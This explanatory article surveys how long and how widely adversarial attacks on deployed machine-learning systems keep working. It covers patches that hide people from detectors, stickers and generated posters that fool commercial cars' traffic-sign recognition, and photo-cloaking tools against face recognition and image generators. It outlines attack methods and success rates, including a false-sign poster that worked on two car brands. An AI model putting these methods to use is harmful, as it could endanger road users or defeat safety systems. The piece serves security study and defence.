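# How long and how widely attacks on deployed machine-learning systems keep working

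## What it means for an attack to last

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack and defend systems that learn from data, such as spam filters, face recognition and chatbots. The first demonstrations against spam filters date from 2004. In 2013 two groups independently worked out a general way of fooling neural networks, and the field has grown very fast since. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024. A typical attack paper shows that an attack works. For anyone defending a real system, it is often more important to know whether the attack would still work next month or on somebody else's system.

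*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) describes a pattern designed to hide people from object detectors, which are programs that find people, cars and other objects in an image and draw a box around each. The researchers had one such detector, YOLOv2, on their own machines. They knew all its parameters and could adjust the pattern over hundreds of rounds while watching the detector's scores. On ordinary photographs, YOLOv2 scored 63.6 out of 100 at finding people, measured by average precision, which accounts for both missed people and false alarms. When the researchers digitally pasted the pattern over each person, the score fell to 10.7.

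The 10.7 figure is not much help in estimating whether a man could wear this pattern past the cameras of a chain of shops for a year. He has printed the shirt without knowing which detector the shops run. He can't see the detector's output, so he won't learn that the shirt has failed until someone stops him. If the shops change their software during the year, nobody will tell him.

### The terms

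Attack durability is how long, in calendar time, an attack keeps working while the defender updates or replaces the system. The system here is the whole defender configuration, which includes the model and its version, its instructions, filters, monitoring and the surrounding software. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. More accurate models would not have removed these weaknesses.

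An attack's coverage is the share of configurations the attacker may face where the attack works without changes. It is easy to confuse with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated test conditions. A 90% success rate against one detector leaves coverage unknown because the test included only one configuration.

Test conditions can also greatly affect how well an attack appears to work. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested two published patch attacks on two detectors. Pasted in digitally, the patches cut the YOLOv3 detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55. When the researchers printed the patches and placed them in front of a camera, average confidence was 0.88. The measured success rate also depends on the confidence level researchers choose as the cutoff below which a person counts as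 missed. Wu and colleagues therefore report average precision alongside their success rates, because it averages over all such cutoffs.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker knows. Evasion changes the input to a finished model, as the printed pattern does. Poisoning changes the training data before the model exists. Like evasion, a jailbreak acts on a finished model; it is an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. The attacker knows the model's internals in a white-box attack and sees at most its outputs in a black-box attack. In a transfer attack, someone without inside access to the target builds a white-box attack on a different model they control, called the surrogate, and then uses the result unchanged on the target. Researchers don't fully understand why transfer works as often as it does, but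 several studies in the taxonomy found that different models trained for the same task have partly overlapping boundaries between categories.

An attacker or defender is adaptive if they choose their method after learning what the other side does. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of adaptive attack. An "adapted" attack is built to get round a defence the attacker has studied. A "self-adaptive" attack also adjusts its own settings as it runs, using the target's responses. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, classes a study as non-adaptive if it tests one fixed perturbation against one fixed defence. Under its rule, such a study can't support a claim of robustness against someone who knows the defence or can keep trying. The paper also considers durability,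 in particular whether an attack's effect survives when the defender swaps in another saved version of the model.

### Lasting, covering and going unnoticed

People who call an attack practical may mean that it keeps working over time, that it works on many configurations, or that it goes unnoticed. An attack can have any one of these properties without the others. One tuned to a single product may keep working for years if the product's owner never updates it. Another may work on every product on the market but stop working everywhere within a week because someone published it and all the vendors responded.

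Going unnoticed is the property people most often mistake for durability, because the two tend to go together in practice. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014), a paper on conventional hacking, separates them by giving each means of breaking into a computer two probabilities. Persistence is the probability that it will still be usable in the next period if its owner doesn't use it now, and stealth is the same probability if the owner does. The difference between them is how much a single use reduces the chance of survival. In one of the paper's worked examples, use halves that chance.

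The two numbers can be low for different reasons. A vendor may replace software on its normal schedule and so end an attack that nobody had detected. An attack can also keep working after it is discovered. Axelrod and Iliev describe the Chinese military's espionage of the time as frequently discovered but still continuing, because many targets had not installed the fixes for known vulnerabilities.

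Making an attack less noticeable to people can also make it weaker. *DAP* (2023) compared several printed patterns that hide people from detectors, and the pattern that worked best against most detectors was also one that any bystander would notice. Whether that matters depends on who is looking. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of pirates who re-stream a pay-per-view boxing match. The pirates crop the picture or film a television screen to get past the copyright filter, and their viewers don't mind the visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need a change no human could see, and found no compelling case. They do grant that a less noticeable attack may go undetected, and so stay usable, for longer.

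### One success, every success, or most

How much durability or coverage an attacker needs depends on his goal. A thief who wants one file needs to succeed only once. A man wearing a shirt with an adversarial pattern may need it to work every time, if the first failure gets him arrested. A spammer is content when most of his messages reach most inboxes.

Suppose an attack must succeed on all of N occasions, and that the occasions are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds on another. Then the chances multiply:

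P(all N) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

An attack with a 90% chance of surviving any given month has only a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of surviving twelve months. Its half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working, is between six and seven months. To have an 80% chance of lasting the year, it would need about a 98.2% chance of surviving each month.

If any one success will do, the failures multiply instead:

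P(at least one of N) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

If an attack has an 80% chance of beating each of five independent configurations, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of beating all five and a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of beating at least one. The usefulness of an attack with a reported 80% success rate therefore depends on whether the attacker needs to beat every configuration or only one.

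Under the any-of-N rule, an attacker with enough attempts defeats even very good defences. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) describes an attacker who has a copy of a detector that catches 99.9% of malicious inputs. He generates a few thousand inputs, tests them on his copy, and sends only the few that get through. With 3,000 inputs, he should expect three to pass, and the chance that at least one does is about 95%. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020), which models network security as a game, applies the same logic by treating the whole system as compromised once the attacker has broken any one of its sub-configurations.

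All this assumes that repeated attempts take little effort, which *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) states as an assumption about its persistent attacker. A defender can make repeated attempts harder. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt even with thorough knowledge of the system, and they suggest making systems stop responding after several bad inputs. If the attacker facing the 99.9% detector can't test attacks offline and the system locks him out after five tries, his chance of success falls from 95% to about 0.5%.

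What looks like a single attempt sometimes has an all-of-N requirement. For example, a camera takes many frames as a person walks past. In video experiments by Evtimov and colleagues, physical attacks brought the model's output close to what the attacker wanted in some frames and had no effect in others. If a pattern hides its wearer in 95% of frames, the chance that it hides him in all of 100 independent frames is 0.6%. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, and so far from independent, which means the true figure could be much higher.

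### When failures come together

The same worry applies to the five configurations. Suppose they are the same model under five brand names. Then the attack beats all of them or none, and the sums change:

| Attacker's goal | Five independent configurations | Five copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Beat at least one | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Beat at least three | 94% | 80% |
| Beat all five | 33% | 80% |

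So correlation helps an attacker who needs every attempt to succeed and hurts one who needs only a single success. A bank that puts five filters in a row, so that an attack has to get past all of them, therefore wants their weaknesses to be as different as possible. Correlation doesn't change average coverage. In either column, the attacker should expect to beat four configurations out of five on average, but with copies he beats either all five or none.

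Real systems within one family of models are very similar, so an attack built on one can work on another. Wu and colleagues retrained YOLOv2 from scratch, keeping the design but producing new parameters, and the pattern they had built on the original cut the new detector's score from 62.7 to 7.5. Retraining in this way therefore gives a defender little protection. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports a similar result across versions, with a patch made for YOLOv5 succeeding 87% of the time against YOLOv2.

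The evidence on transfer between model families is less consistent. In *AdvSerial*, patches made for YOLO models succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different, two-stage design. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), which printed one of the first patches to hide people from YOLO, also reports poor transfer to Faster R-CNN. But *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) claims strong transfer in both directions, and in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the YOLOv2 pattern lowered the score of one version of Faster R-CNN from 78.7 to 21.1. A plain grey rectangle lowered it to 45.9, so a fair part of that drop comes from covering people up. The studies built their patches differently and measured different things, so their results can't be combined into one number.

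(Correction to the last sentence: it should end "and no single number fits them all.")

The studies do agree that models from the same family tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks. An attacker who tests a pattern on five versions of YOLO therefore learns little about whether it works on other detectors, and running all five protects a defender little more than running one.

Correlation also affects how long an attack lasts. The 28% figure applies if every month carries the same risk. Suppose half of the shops never update their software, while the other half update often enough that the attack has only an 80% chance of surviving each month there. The average survival rate in the first month is still 90%, but after a year the attack works in about 53% of shops, nearly all of them ones that never update. Multiplying out a single monthly survival rate can badly understate how long an attack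 lingers among neglected systems. It can also overstate how long an attack lasts if all the shops rent their detector from one supplier, because one update can end the attack everywhere on the same day.

### Who commits first

Gilmer and colleagues ask who goes first in any contest between attacker and defender, and whether the game repeats. The defender has a large advantage if the attacker goes first. Any recipe for making malicious inputs that doesn't depend on the defender's model will produce inputs of a certain kind, and the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. If the defender goes first, the attacker has the advantage, because they can study the finished defence and look for whatever it misses. Most academic work on defences assumes that the defender goes first, and the record is poor. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three follow-up papers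 showed to be weaker than first reported.

How long an attack must last depends on the order in which the attacker and defender act. An attack with a 90% chance of surviving each month has about a 99.6% chance of surviving a single day and a 28% chance of surviving a year. A spammer who can rewrite his message every morning needs it to last only until the next morning, so the one-year figure doesn't matter to him. He needs a way to tell that yesterday's message stopped getting through and an easy way to make another.

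Some attackers can't change their attack once they have released it. Stickers on a traffic sign stay the same while carmakers update their software, and a person who alters photos before posting them, to defeat future face recognition, can't recall copies that others have already saved. Poisoning nearly always has this limitation, because the attacker plants the data before anyone trains the model. Such attacks may have to work against defences that don't exist yet. In small-scale image tests, *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (2021) found that switching to a defence the attacker had not prepared for usually made the attack less successful, though in a few cases an arbitrary switch did not help.

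In most real contests, attacker and defender both move repeatedly, and how fast they move matters more than who moves first. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which a company deploys a model hardened against the attacks it knows, researchers later publish a new kind of attack, and the company has to repair the model without losing its earlier protection. The attacker can exploit the weakness from the day he learns of it until the day the repair reaches the system he is attacking.

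## Stickers on traffic signs tested against commercial cars

Many new cars recognize traffic signs. A camera films the road, a neural network detects signs in the images, and the dashboard shows the speed limit or a STOP symbol. Some cars also pass the speed limit to the cruise control.

Researchers have been designing stickers and posters to fool these systems for years. Some are hiding attacks, which make the system miss a real sign, and others are appearing attacks, which make it report a sign that isn't there. Until recently, researchers mostly tested these attacks on models they had downloaded or trained themselves, so it was unclear how commercial cars would respond.

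Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks on commercial cars and presented the results in 2025 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). UC Irvine (2025), where Wang did the work as a doctoral student, called the study the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling car brands.

### Thirty combinations

The researchers rebuilt the three attacks using two surrogate models, made versions for STOP signs and speed limit signs, and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They ran 30 of the possible combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, three times each.

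Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed, a success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% on academic models. At that rate, about 15 of the 30 would have worked.

The other two combinations, both targeting the same car's STOP-sign recognition, worked every time. Each of those two stickers worked on only one of the four car models in this small sample.

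Three drives are too few to say much about any single combination. An attack that works on 40% of drives would fail all three about 22% of the time (0.6³). The failed combinations are more convincing taken together, because they add up to 84 drives without a success. If the drives were independent and each had even a 10% chance of success, the chance of 84 failures would be about 0.01%.

The conditions were narrow, however. Wang and colleagues drove slowly, on sunny afternoons. They also had to reproduce the attacks, since they didn't have the original stickers. If some of their copies were worse than the originals, 6.67% is too low. (At least two of the copies clearly worked.)

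### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the failures may be a design they call spatial memorization, in which the system keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. This is presumably useful in ordinary driving, where a lorry can briefly block the camera's view of a sign that still applies.

Researchers tested whether cars remember traffic signs by showing each car a sign for one to three seconds and then hiding it for 20 to 60 seconds. Three of the four cars remembered the sign after it was hidden, whereas a system that relied only on the current camera picture would have dropped it soon after it disappeared.

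To see what this does to an attack, suppose the system checks the camera picture at N moments as the car approaches, and the attack works at s of them. A success rate per frame is the fraction s/N. If the car has the memory, the outcome of the whole approach follows a different rule:

- A hiding attack succeeds only if s = N.
- An appearing attack succeeds if s ≥ 1.

Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that works in 50% of frames. If it is a hiding attack, its success rate for the whole approach is 0%, because the system detects the real sign in the other frames and needs only one detection to store it. If it is an appearing attack, its success rate is 100%. These are the same every-success and any-success rules, applied to the frames of a single approach.

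The success rate per frame can be very misleading, so Wang and colleagues designed new measures of success that account for the memory and used them to re-evaluate earlier attacks. Some of their findings contradicted claims in the original papers.

Wang told UC Irvine that the memory makes it harder to hide a sign and makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The university's announcement stressed how cheap and easy sticker attacks are. The calculation for false signs supports that emphasis much better than the road test does, since 28 of the 30 combinations tested failed.

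### Other reasons for the failures

The memory can't explain every failed attack. One of the four cars doesn't have it and still resisted every attack. The stickers did defeat STOP-sign recognition in a car that has it. The memory should help an appearing attack, so it can't explain why one fails.

A simpler possibility is that most of the stickers never transferred to the networks in the cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used digital images to test an older appearing attack called SIB on eight detectors. The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on YOLOv3, the model it was designed on. On the other seven, its success rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%, and it was below 5% on five of them. If the network in a commercial car is like one of those five, an attack of this kind will usually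 fail whether or not the car remembers signs.

It's hard to tell from outside the system how many failures each cause accounts for. The dashboard shows only the end result, so a sticker that fooled the network in 95% of frames looks the same to someone in the car as one that never fooled it. Telling them apart would require the system's frame-by-frame output, which generally only the manufacturers have.

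Distance probably matters too. A hiding sticker has to work from the moment the camera could first have read the clean sign, when the sticker is still small in the picture. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested printed signs with patches around the edge and found that the attacks succeeded less often as the camera moved further away. The prints were A4, much smaller than real signs, so the distances at which the patches failed don't carry over to a road.

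### A false sign that worked on two cars

Ma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the NDSS study, have since reported a far more successful attack on commercial cars. They used an image generator to make posters that look like graffiti or an advertising logo to people but that a detector classifies as a particular traffic sign. They designed the posters using YOLOv5 as the detector and printed them 60 cm square.

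They then drove cars from two leading brands past the posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. Someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory had cleared, so that one success couldn't be counted several times. A false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" sign appeared in 97% of runs.

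This is far higher than 6.67%, but the two results don't contradict each other. The newer study tested only appearing attacks, which the memory makes more likely to succeed. Its posters also transfer better than the older designs. In outdoor tests of a false STOP sign on six detectors other than YOLOv5, the average success rate per frame ranged from 64% on YOLOv4 to 100% on Faster R-CNN. The studies used different kinds of attack, generation methods and signs, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much each difference contributes to the gap. The 97% is good evidence that a false sign can fool some current cars, but it isn't evidence that anyone can now hide a real sign from them.

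An independent repeat would be valuable, given the shared authors and the paper's decision not to name the brands. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) provides some older support for the general point. It describes a drone that made a commercial driver-assistance camera issue a false notification by projecting a traffic sign.

The posters would also have to stay up. Ma and colleagues showed images to 121 people, and 21% of them took the new design for a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. When asked whether the image was likely to appear in daily life, 41% said yes for the new design and 12% for SIB. Most people still found the new design odd, and someone who finds a roadside poster odd may report it or take it down.

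### Getting the car to react

A false reading can appear on the dashboard without changing how the car drives. To affect the driving, it has to come early enough, and often last long enough, for the rest of the driving software to act on it.

Ma and colleagues tested this in a simulator by placing a false STOP sign by the road and counting how often the simulated car stopped over ten runs with different starting positions. The car stopped every time for their own poster and never for SIB or for two versions of another older attack. SIB worked only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision, while the new poster worked from as far as 30. So one detection is enough for an appearing attack to put the symbol on the dashboard, but an attacker who wants an emergency stop needs the detection to come in time.

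Attacks on other objects have the same problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. That system also tracked objects over time, planned a path and controlled the car.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani (2026) argues in *Dynamic Deception* that attacks fail because most last only briefly once the car is moving. In his simulator tests, a single pedestrian wearing an adversarial pattern did not affect the car in any of ten runs. Two pedestrians wearing such patterns and standing still also failed. When the two moved in coordination, so that the false signal persisted for a few seconds, the car came to a full stop in up to 50% of runs.

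### Speed, light and weather

Road tests at low speed give the camera more frames of each sign, so a hiding attack has more chances to fail and an appearing attack has more chances to succeed. A car doing 15 km/h takes about seven seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign. At 100 km/h it takes about one second, and the camera gets roughly a seventh as many frames. Wang and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how well hiding stickers work on a fast road, although motion blur and the greater distance at which a fast car must read signs could easily cancel out this effect.

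Safety concerns make it hard to test whether these attacks work at normal driving speeds. *TPatch* (2024), which describes a patch that stays harmless until the attacker triggers it, reports tests only at 5, 10 and 15 km/h. Even in that range, one of its success measures was lower at 15 km/h because the camera captured fewer frames.

Ma and colleagues did vary the light, though with a separate camera and detector and not with the commercial cars. These are their success rates per frame:

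| Light | False STOP sign | False 5 km/h sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

At night, the false STOP sign's success rate fell by almost half, while the speed limit sign's barely changed. Ma and colleagues argue that even the 47.8% success rate could amount to 100% in a car that remembers signs. This follows from the rule above, but it is a calculation, and they tested the cars only in sunshine.

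Bad visibility can also help an attacker. *AdvSerial*, which uses patches to hide pedestrians, compared five kinds of weather and found that the patches worked best on clear nights and in foggy rain, with a success rate of 79.17% in both. The difference is likely because a false sign has to be detected to work, while a hiding patch only has to prevent a detection that fog or darkness has already made less likely.

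*Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) describes patterns shown on screens attached to a car. The researchers developed them in an underground car park. When they repeated the test outdoors at noon, the success rate was only 15% to 23%, depending on the version, because sunlight reflected off the screens and blinded the camera. Good weather can therefore affect screens and printed posters differently, and an attack that survives one change of conditions may not survive another.

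### What a month outdoors would do

A sticker on a real sign has to survive sun, rain and dirt, but researchers have done little to measure whether it does. They usually alter images to simulate outdoor conditions instead. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), for example, applies one of seven treatments at random to each picture, including rain streaks, patches of white haze, an autumn colour shift and no change at all. This is a reasonable test of whether a pattern still works when the view is poor, but it can't show whether the ink fades or the glue fails.

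*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes an attack that imitates natural damage to signs, such as fading, cracks, corrosion and dirt. Such an attack might stay up for a long time, because a road crew could mistake the altered sign for an old one. The classifier still misread the signs after the researchers added simulated fog and other distortions. However, these were tests on a classifier, and nobody left the signs outside to see how real damage would affect the attack.

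*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) provides the only measurement in days. It describes patches of fluorescent ink, which is meant to be transparent until the attacker triggers it. The researchers followed the ink for up to five days and found that air and moisture made it less transparent, so it might become slightly visible before use. They report that people and cameras in passing vehicles still couldn't see it. This shows only that the ink can go unnoticed for five days. Road signs stay up for years, and how long any of these attacks would keep fooling a camera over that time is still unknown.

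### New cameras and old cars

Neither study of commercial cars followed a vehicle through a software update, so neither can give a half-life for the attacks. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is an older, much less formal test that the security company McAfee published in 2020.

McAfee's researchers tested two 2016 Tesla models that used a camera system from Mobileye. They first put four carefully designed stickers on a 35 mph sign, and the car read it as 85. Then they removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working. It still worked with a single piece of black tape, about two inches long, that lengthened the middle stroke of the 3. With the cruise control set to follow the sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

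The researchers also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and it didn't appear to be susceptible, though they describe this testing as very limited. It also compares two generations of hardware in different vehicles, so it doesn't show what a software update alone would have done. Still, the result suggests that the attack stopped working for people who bought new cars with the new generation of the product.

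McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019, and neither expressed any plans to fix it on the existing system. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that Mobileye didn't consider tricking the camera an attack, and that the company said autonomous vehicles would also rely on other sources, such as crowdsourced maps. The same article reports that Teslas with the first version of the hardware can't be upgraded to the newer one. Without a software fix, the tape could keep working on those cars for as long as people drive them.

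## Altered photos meant to defeat future face recognition and image models

McAfee's tape could keep fooling the older Teslas because nobody could upgrade the cars. But companies that copy and keep the altered photos people post can upgrade their software whenever they like, while the alterations in those copies stay as they were on the day of posting.

Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, and LowKey, a web tool built mostly at the University of Maryland, alter a user's photos before the user posts them. If a company trains a face recognition system on the altered photos, the system should fail to recognize the same person in an ordinary picture, such as one from a street camera. Both tools are a response to companies such as Clearview AI, which collected more than 3 billion photos from the internet and built a system that can recognize millions of people who never agreed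 to it.

Altering photos to defeat future models is a form of poisoning, so the usual labels can be confusing. The "attacker" is the user who wants privacy, and the "defender" is the trainer, the company or agency that builds the face recognition model.

### How the tools work

A face recognition system uses a neural network, the feature extractor, to turn each face into a list of numbers called features. Photos of the same person should have similar features. To identify someone in a new photo, the system finds the stored photo with the closest features and returns the name attached to it.

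Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, look for a small change δ to a photo x that moves its features as far as possible:

maximize Dist(Φ(x), Φ(x + δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

Here Φ is the feature extractor and ρ limits how much the photo may visibly change. In practice, Fawkes picks a photo of somebody else and moves the user's features towards that person's. The trainer's system then learns the wrong features for the user's name. When it later receives an unaltered photo of the user, the photo's features are closest to some other person's.

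The user doesn't know which feature extractor the trainer has, so they must build the alteration using surrogate extractors and hope it transfers. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) builds its alterations against four extractors at once. When the alterations were built against only one, some other extractors still ranked the right person among the 50 closest matches up to 53% of the time. With all four, that figure was at most 5.5% on any extractor tested.

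Shan and colleagues claimed that Fawkes gave 100% protection against services from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++. Cherepanova and colleagues, who developed LowKey, ran a larger test on Amazon's service. It correctly identified 93.7% of photos of unprotected people, 77.5% of photos of Fawkes users and 0.6% of photos of LowKey users. The LowKey team points out that the original Fawkes tests gave the services only 50 stored images to search, which may explain much of the difference.

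These tests covered the services as they were at the time, but some claims were about future models. SciTechDaily reported in 2020 that the Fawkes team expected altered photos to make future models unable to recognize a person. Ben Zhao, a member of the team, told his department's news service, UChicago CS, that he expected some short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would have a lasting role.

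### The static and the dynamic game

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that such claims ignore what the trainer can do later. They began by writing down the game that earlier work had more or less assumed, which they call static:

1. The user alters their photos and posts them under their own name.
2. The trainer collects the altered photos and trains a model on them.
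3. The model sees a new, unaltered photo of the user.
4. The user wins if the model gets the name wrong and the altered photos still look close to the originals.

The static game ends there. In reality, people keep posting photos and trainers keep collecting them, so the dynamic game has many rounds, and both sides may change their methods between rounds. Each round goes like this:

1. The user alters some new photos with the best tool available and posts them.
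2. The trainer adds them to all the photos from earlier rounds.
3. The trainer builds a model from any part of this collection, using any method known by then.
4. The model sees new, unaltered photos of the user.

Suppose that in 2025 the trainer finds a method that resists every alteration used up to 2024. The trainer can then use only photos from before 2025. The user may have a much better tool by then, but it protects only newer photos, which the trainer doesn't need. This works because faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who call it a retroactive defence, cite research in which a model trained on photos of people at 20 could still reliably recognize them at 30.

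A trainer who knows nothing about Fawkes or LowKey can get such a method by waiting for face recognition to improve. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this trainer oblivious. An adaptive trainer instead runs the tool on a set of photos and trains a model to recognize the altered and original versions as the same person. Running the tool is easy because it has to be public for ordinary people to use it. The user can't adapt in return, because they never see the trainer's model or find out whether the alteration worked.

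A tool could make the adaptive trainer's job harder by using a secret random element for each user, so that learning to resist one person's alterations wouldn't help with another's. This wouldn't help against a trainer who waits. Neither tool does this, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that how to do it is an open problem.

### Why no arms race follows

A better alteration tool can't protect photos that the trainer already has, so the user can't respond to the trainer's improvements as each side can in an arms race. A photo posted today has to fool every model that anyone tries on it for as long as the user still looks like the photo. The trainer needs only one model that defeats the alteration, and can then keep using it.

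Fawkes was released in July 2020. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), its developers reported evidence in early 2021 that Microsoft was training its Azure service to resist Fawkes, and they promptly patched the tool. A 2021 University of Chicago news item called the contest with Azure a "cat-and-mouse arms race."

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested whether updating Fawkes helps someone who has already used an older version. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, caused a 100% error rate in Celeb1M, the face model it targets. When they altered half of a user's photos with the original version 0.3 and the other half with version 1.0, the error rate was only 6%. Updating therefore couldn't restore the privacy of the half million people who had downloaded the original.

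The wearer, rather than the trainer, has the advantage when people alter their appearance in front of the camera, for instance with patterned glasses. The trainer has to commit to a model first, and a wearer who learns that a pattern has failed can replace it. Shan and colleagues had criticized such accessories because any tracker could defeat them by updating its model. Altered photos turned out to have the same weakness, and a user can't take them back.

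### Testing old alterations on other models

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They chose one celebrity as the user and altered all of that person's training photos (70% of their photos) but no one else's. They then tested whether the system could identify the user in the remaining photos by finding the nearest neighbour, the stored photo with the closest features. They repeated this with 20 different users and averaged the error rates.

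The WebFace extractor got 8% of photos wrong for unprotected people and 55% to 77% wrong for people using one of the tools. So the tools worked on a model that wasn't prepared for them. The results for the other extractors were more mixed:

| Face model | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | works | works | works |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | fails | works | works |
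| Celeb1M | fails | works (100% error) | works |
| MagFace (March 2021) | fails | fails | works |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | fails | fails | fails (16% error) |
| WebFace, retrained on altered photos | fails | fails | fails |

The last row covers the adaptive trainer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues retrained WebFace on original and altered photos of 265 people and tested it on others. The retrained model's error rate was no higher for people who used the tools than for anyone else. They also trained a detector that told altered photos from unaltered ones with 99.8% accuracy for both tools. A trainer could use it to throw out a user's altered photos and keep any unaltered ones.

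CLIP, which defeated LowKey, is a general image model that OpenAI released in January 2021, the same month as LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained it further on face photos, which made it more accurate but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. They then blended the original and retrained versions to get both accuracy and resistance. The blended model's error rate was 16% for LowKey users, still about twice its rate on ordinary photos.

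They present these tools as broken by newer technology within a year, but the dates only partly support this. Fawkes 0.3 failed against models that were older than it was, so its coverage was already poor at release. Fawkes 1.0 failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey still worked against MagFace, so a trainer who switched to that newer model in March 2021 would not have defeated it. The table is strong evidence that the tools fail against some models a trainer might choose, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they stop working.

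A separate experiment measures the effect of time more directly, although it doesn't involve faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, to fool four leading models from around 2015. They then showed the same pictures to later models. These are some of the results, with accuracy measured by the model's first guess:

| Model | Published | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
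|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The attack gets weaker over time, but not steadily. If working means removing more than half of a model's accuracy, the attack first failed against a model from 2018, roughly three years on, but still worked against one from April 2020. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call it near-ineffective against later models, which seems a little strong, given that even the best of them lost 26 points of accuracy.

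A trainer might not want a more resistant model if it is less accurate for people who don't alter their photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this tradeoff by running the accurate model, MagFace, first and using the resistant one only when MagFace's confidence was low. Fewer than 2% of ordinary photos went through both models, and the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

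Conditions outside the laboratory could help either the users or the trainer. The researchers used tidy collections of photos with one protected user at a time, which may have made the trainer's job easier. But they counted only the top match, and police might accept a list of 50 candidates. They also assumed that users altered every photo. In their tests, a single unaltered photo among the altered ones broke the protection, and most people have far more than one online. A trainer could also use only photos from before Fawkes existed.

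### From faces to artists' styles

Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* recounts that in 2022 an artist named Van Deun asked the Fawkes team whether the program could protect her work. It couldn't, but the exchange helped lead the team to create two new tools, Glaze and Nightshade.

Glaze is meant to prevent style mimicry, in which a forger further trains an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures until it can make new ones in the same style. Glaze alters the pictures so that the generator learns a different style. Nightshade goes further and tries to corrupt the generator by making it associate the artist's style with unrelated things. As with Fawkes, the artist must alter a picture before anyone downloads it, because they can't change the downloaded copy.

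Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they trained a generator on 18 protected pictures. They tried four ways of weakening the protection before or during training, most of them simple combinations of ordinary image tools such as upscalers. They then showed people pairs of images, one from a generator trained on protected art and one from a generator trained on unprotected art, and asked which looked better or which captured the style better.

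Hönig and colleagues concluded that a forger could easily bypass all three tools, and that the best imitations were indistinguishable in quality from those made with unprotected art. All the techniques they combined already existed when the tools came out, so a forger with little skill could probably have bypassed the tools from the start. Glaze also did much worse when they used a different standard training script from the one its developers had used, without trying to bypass it.

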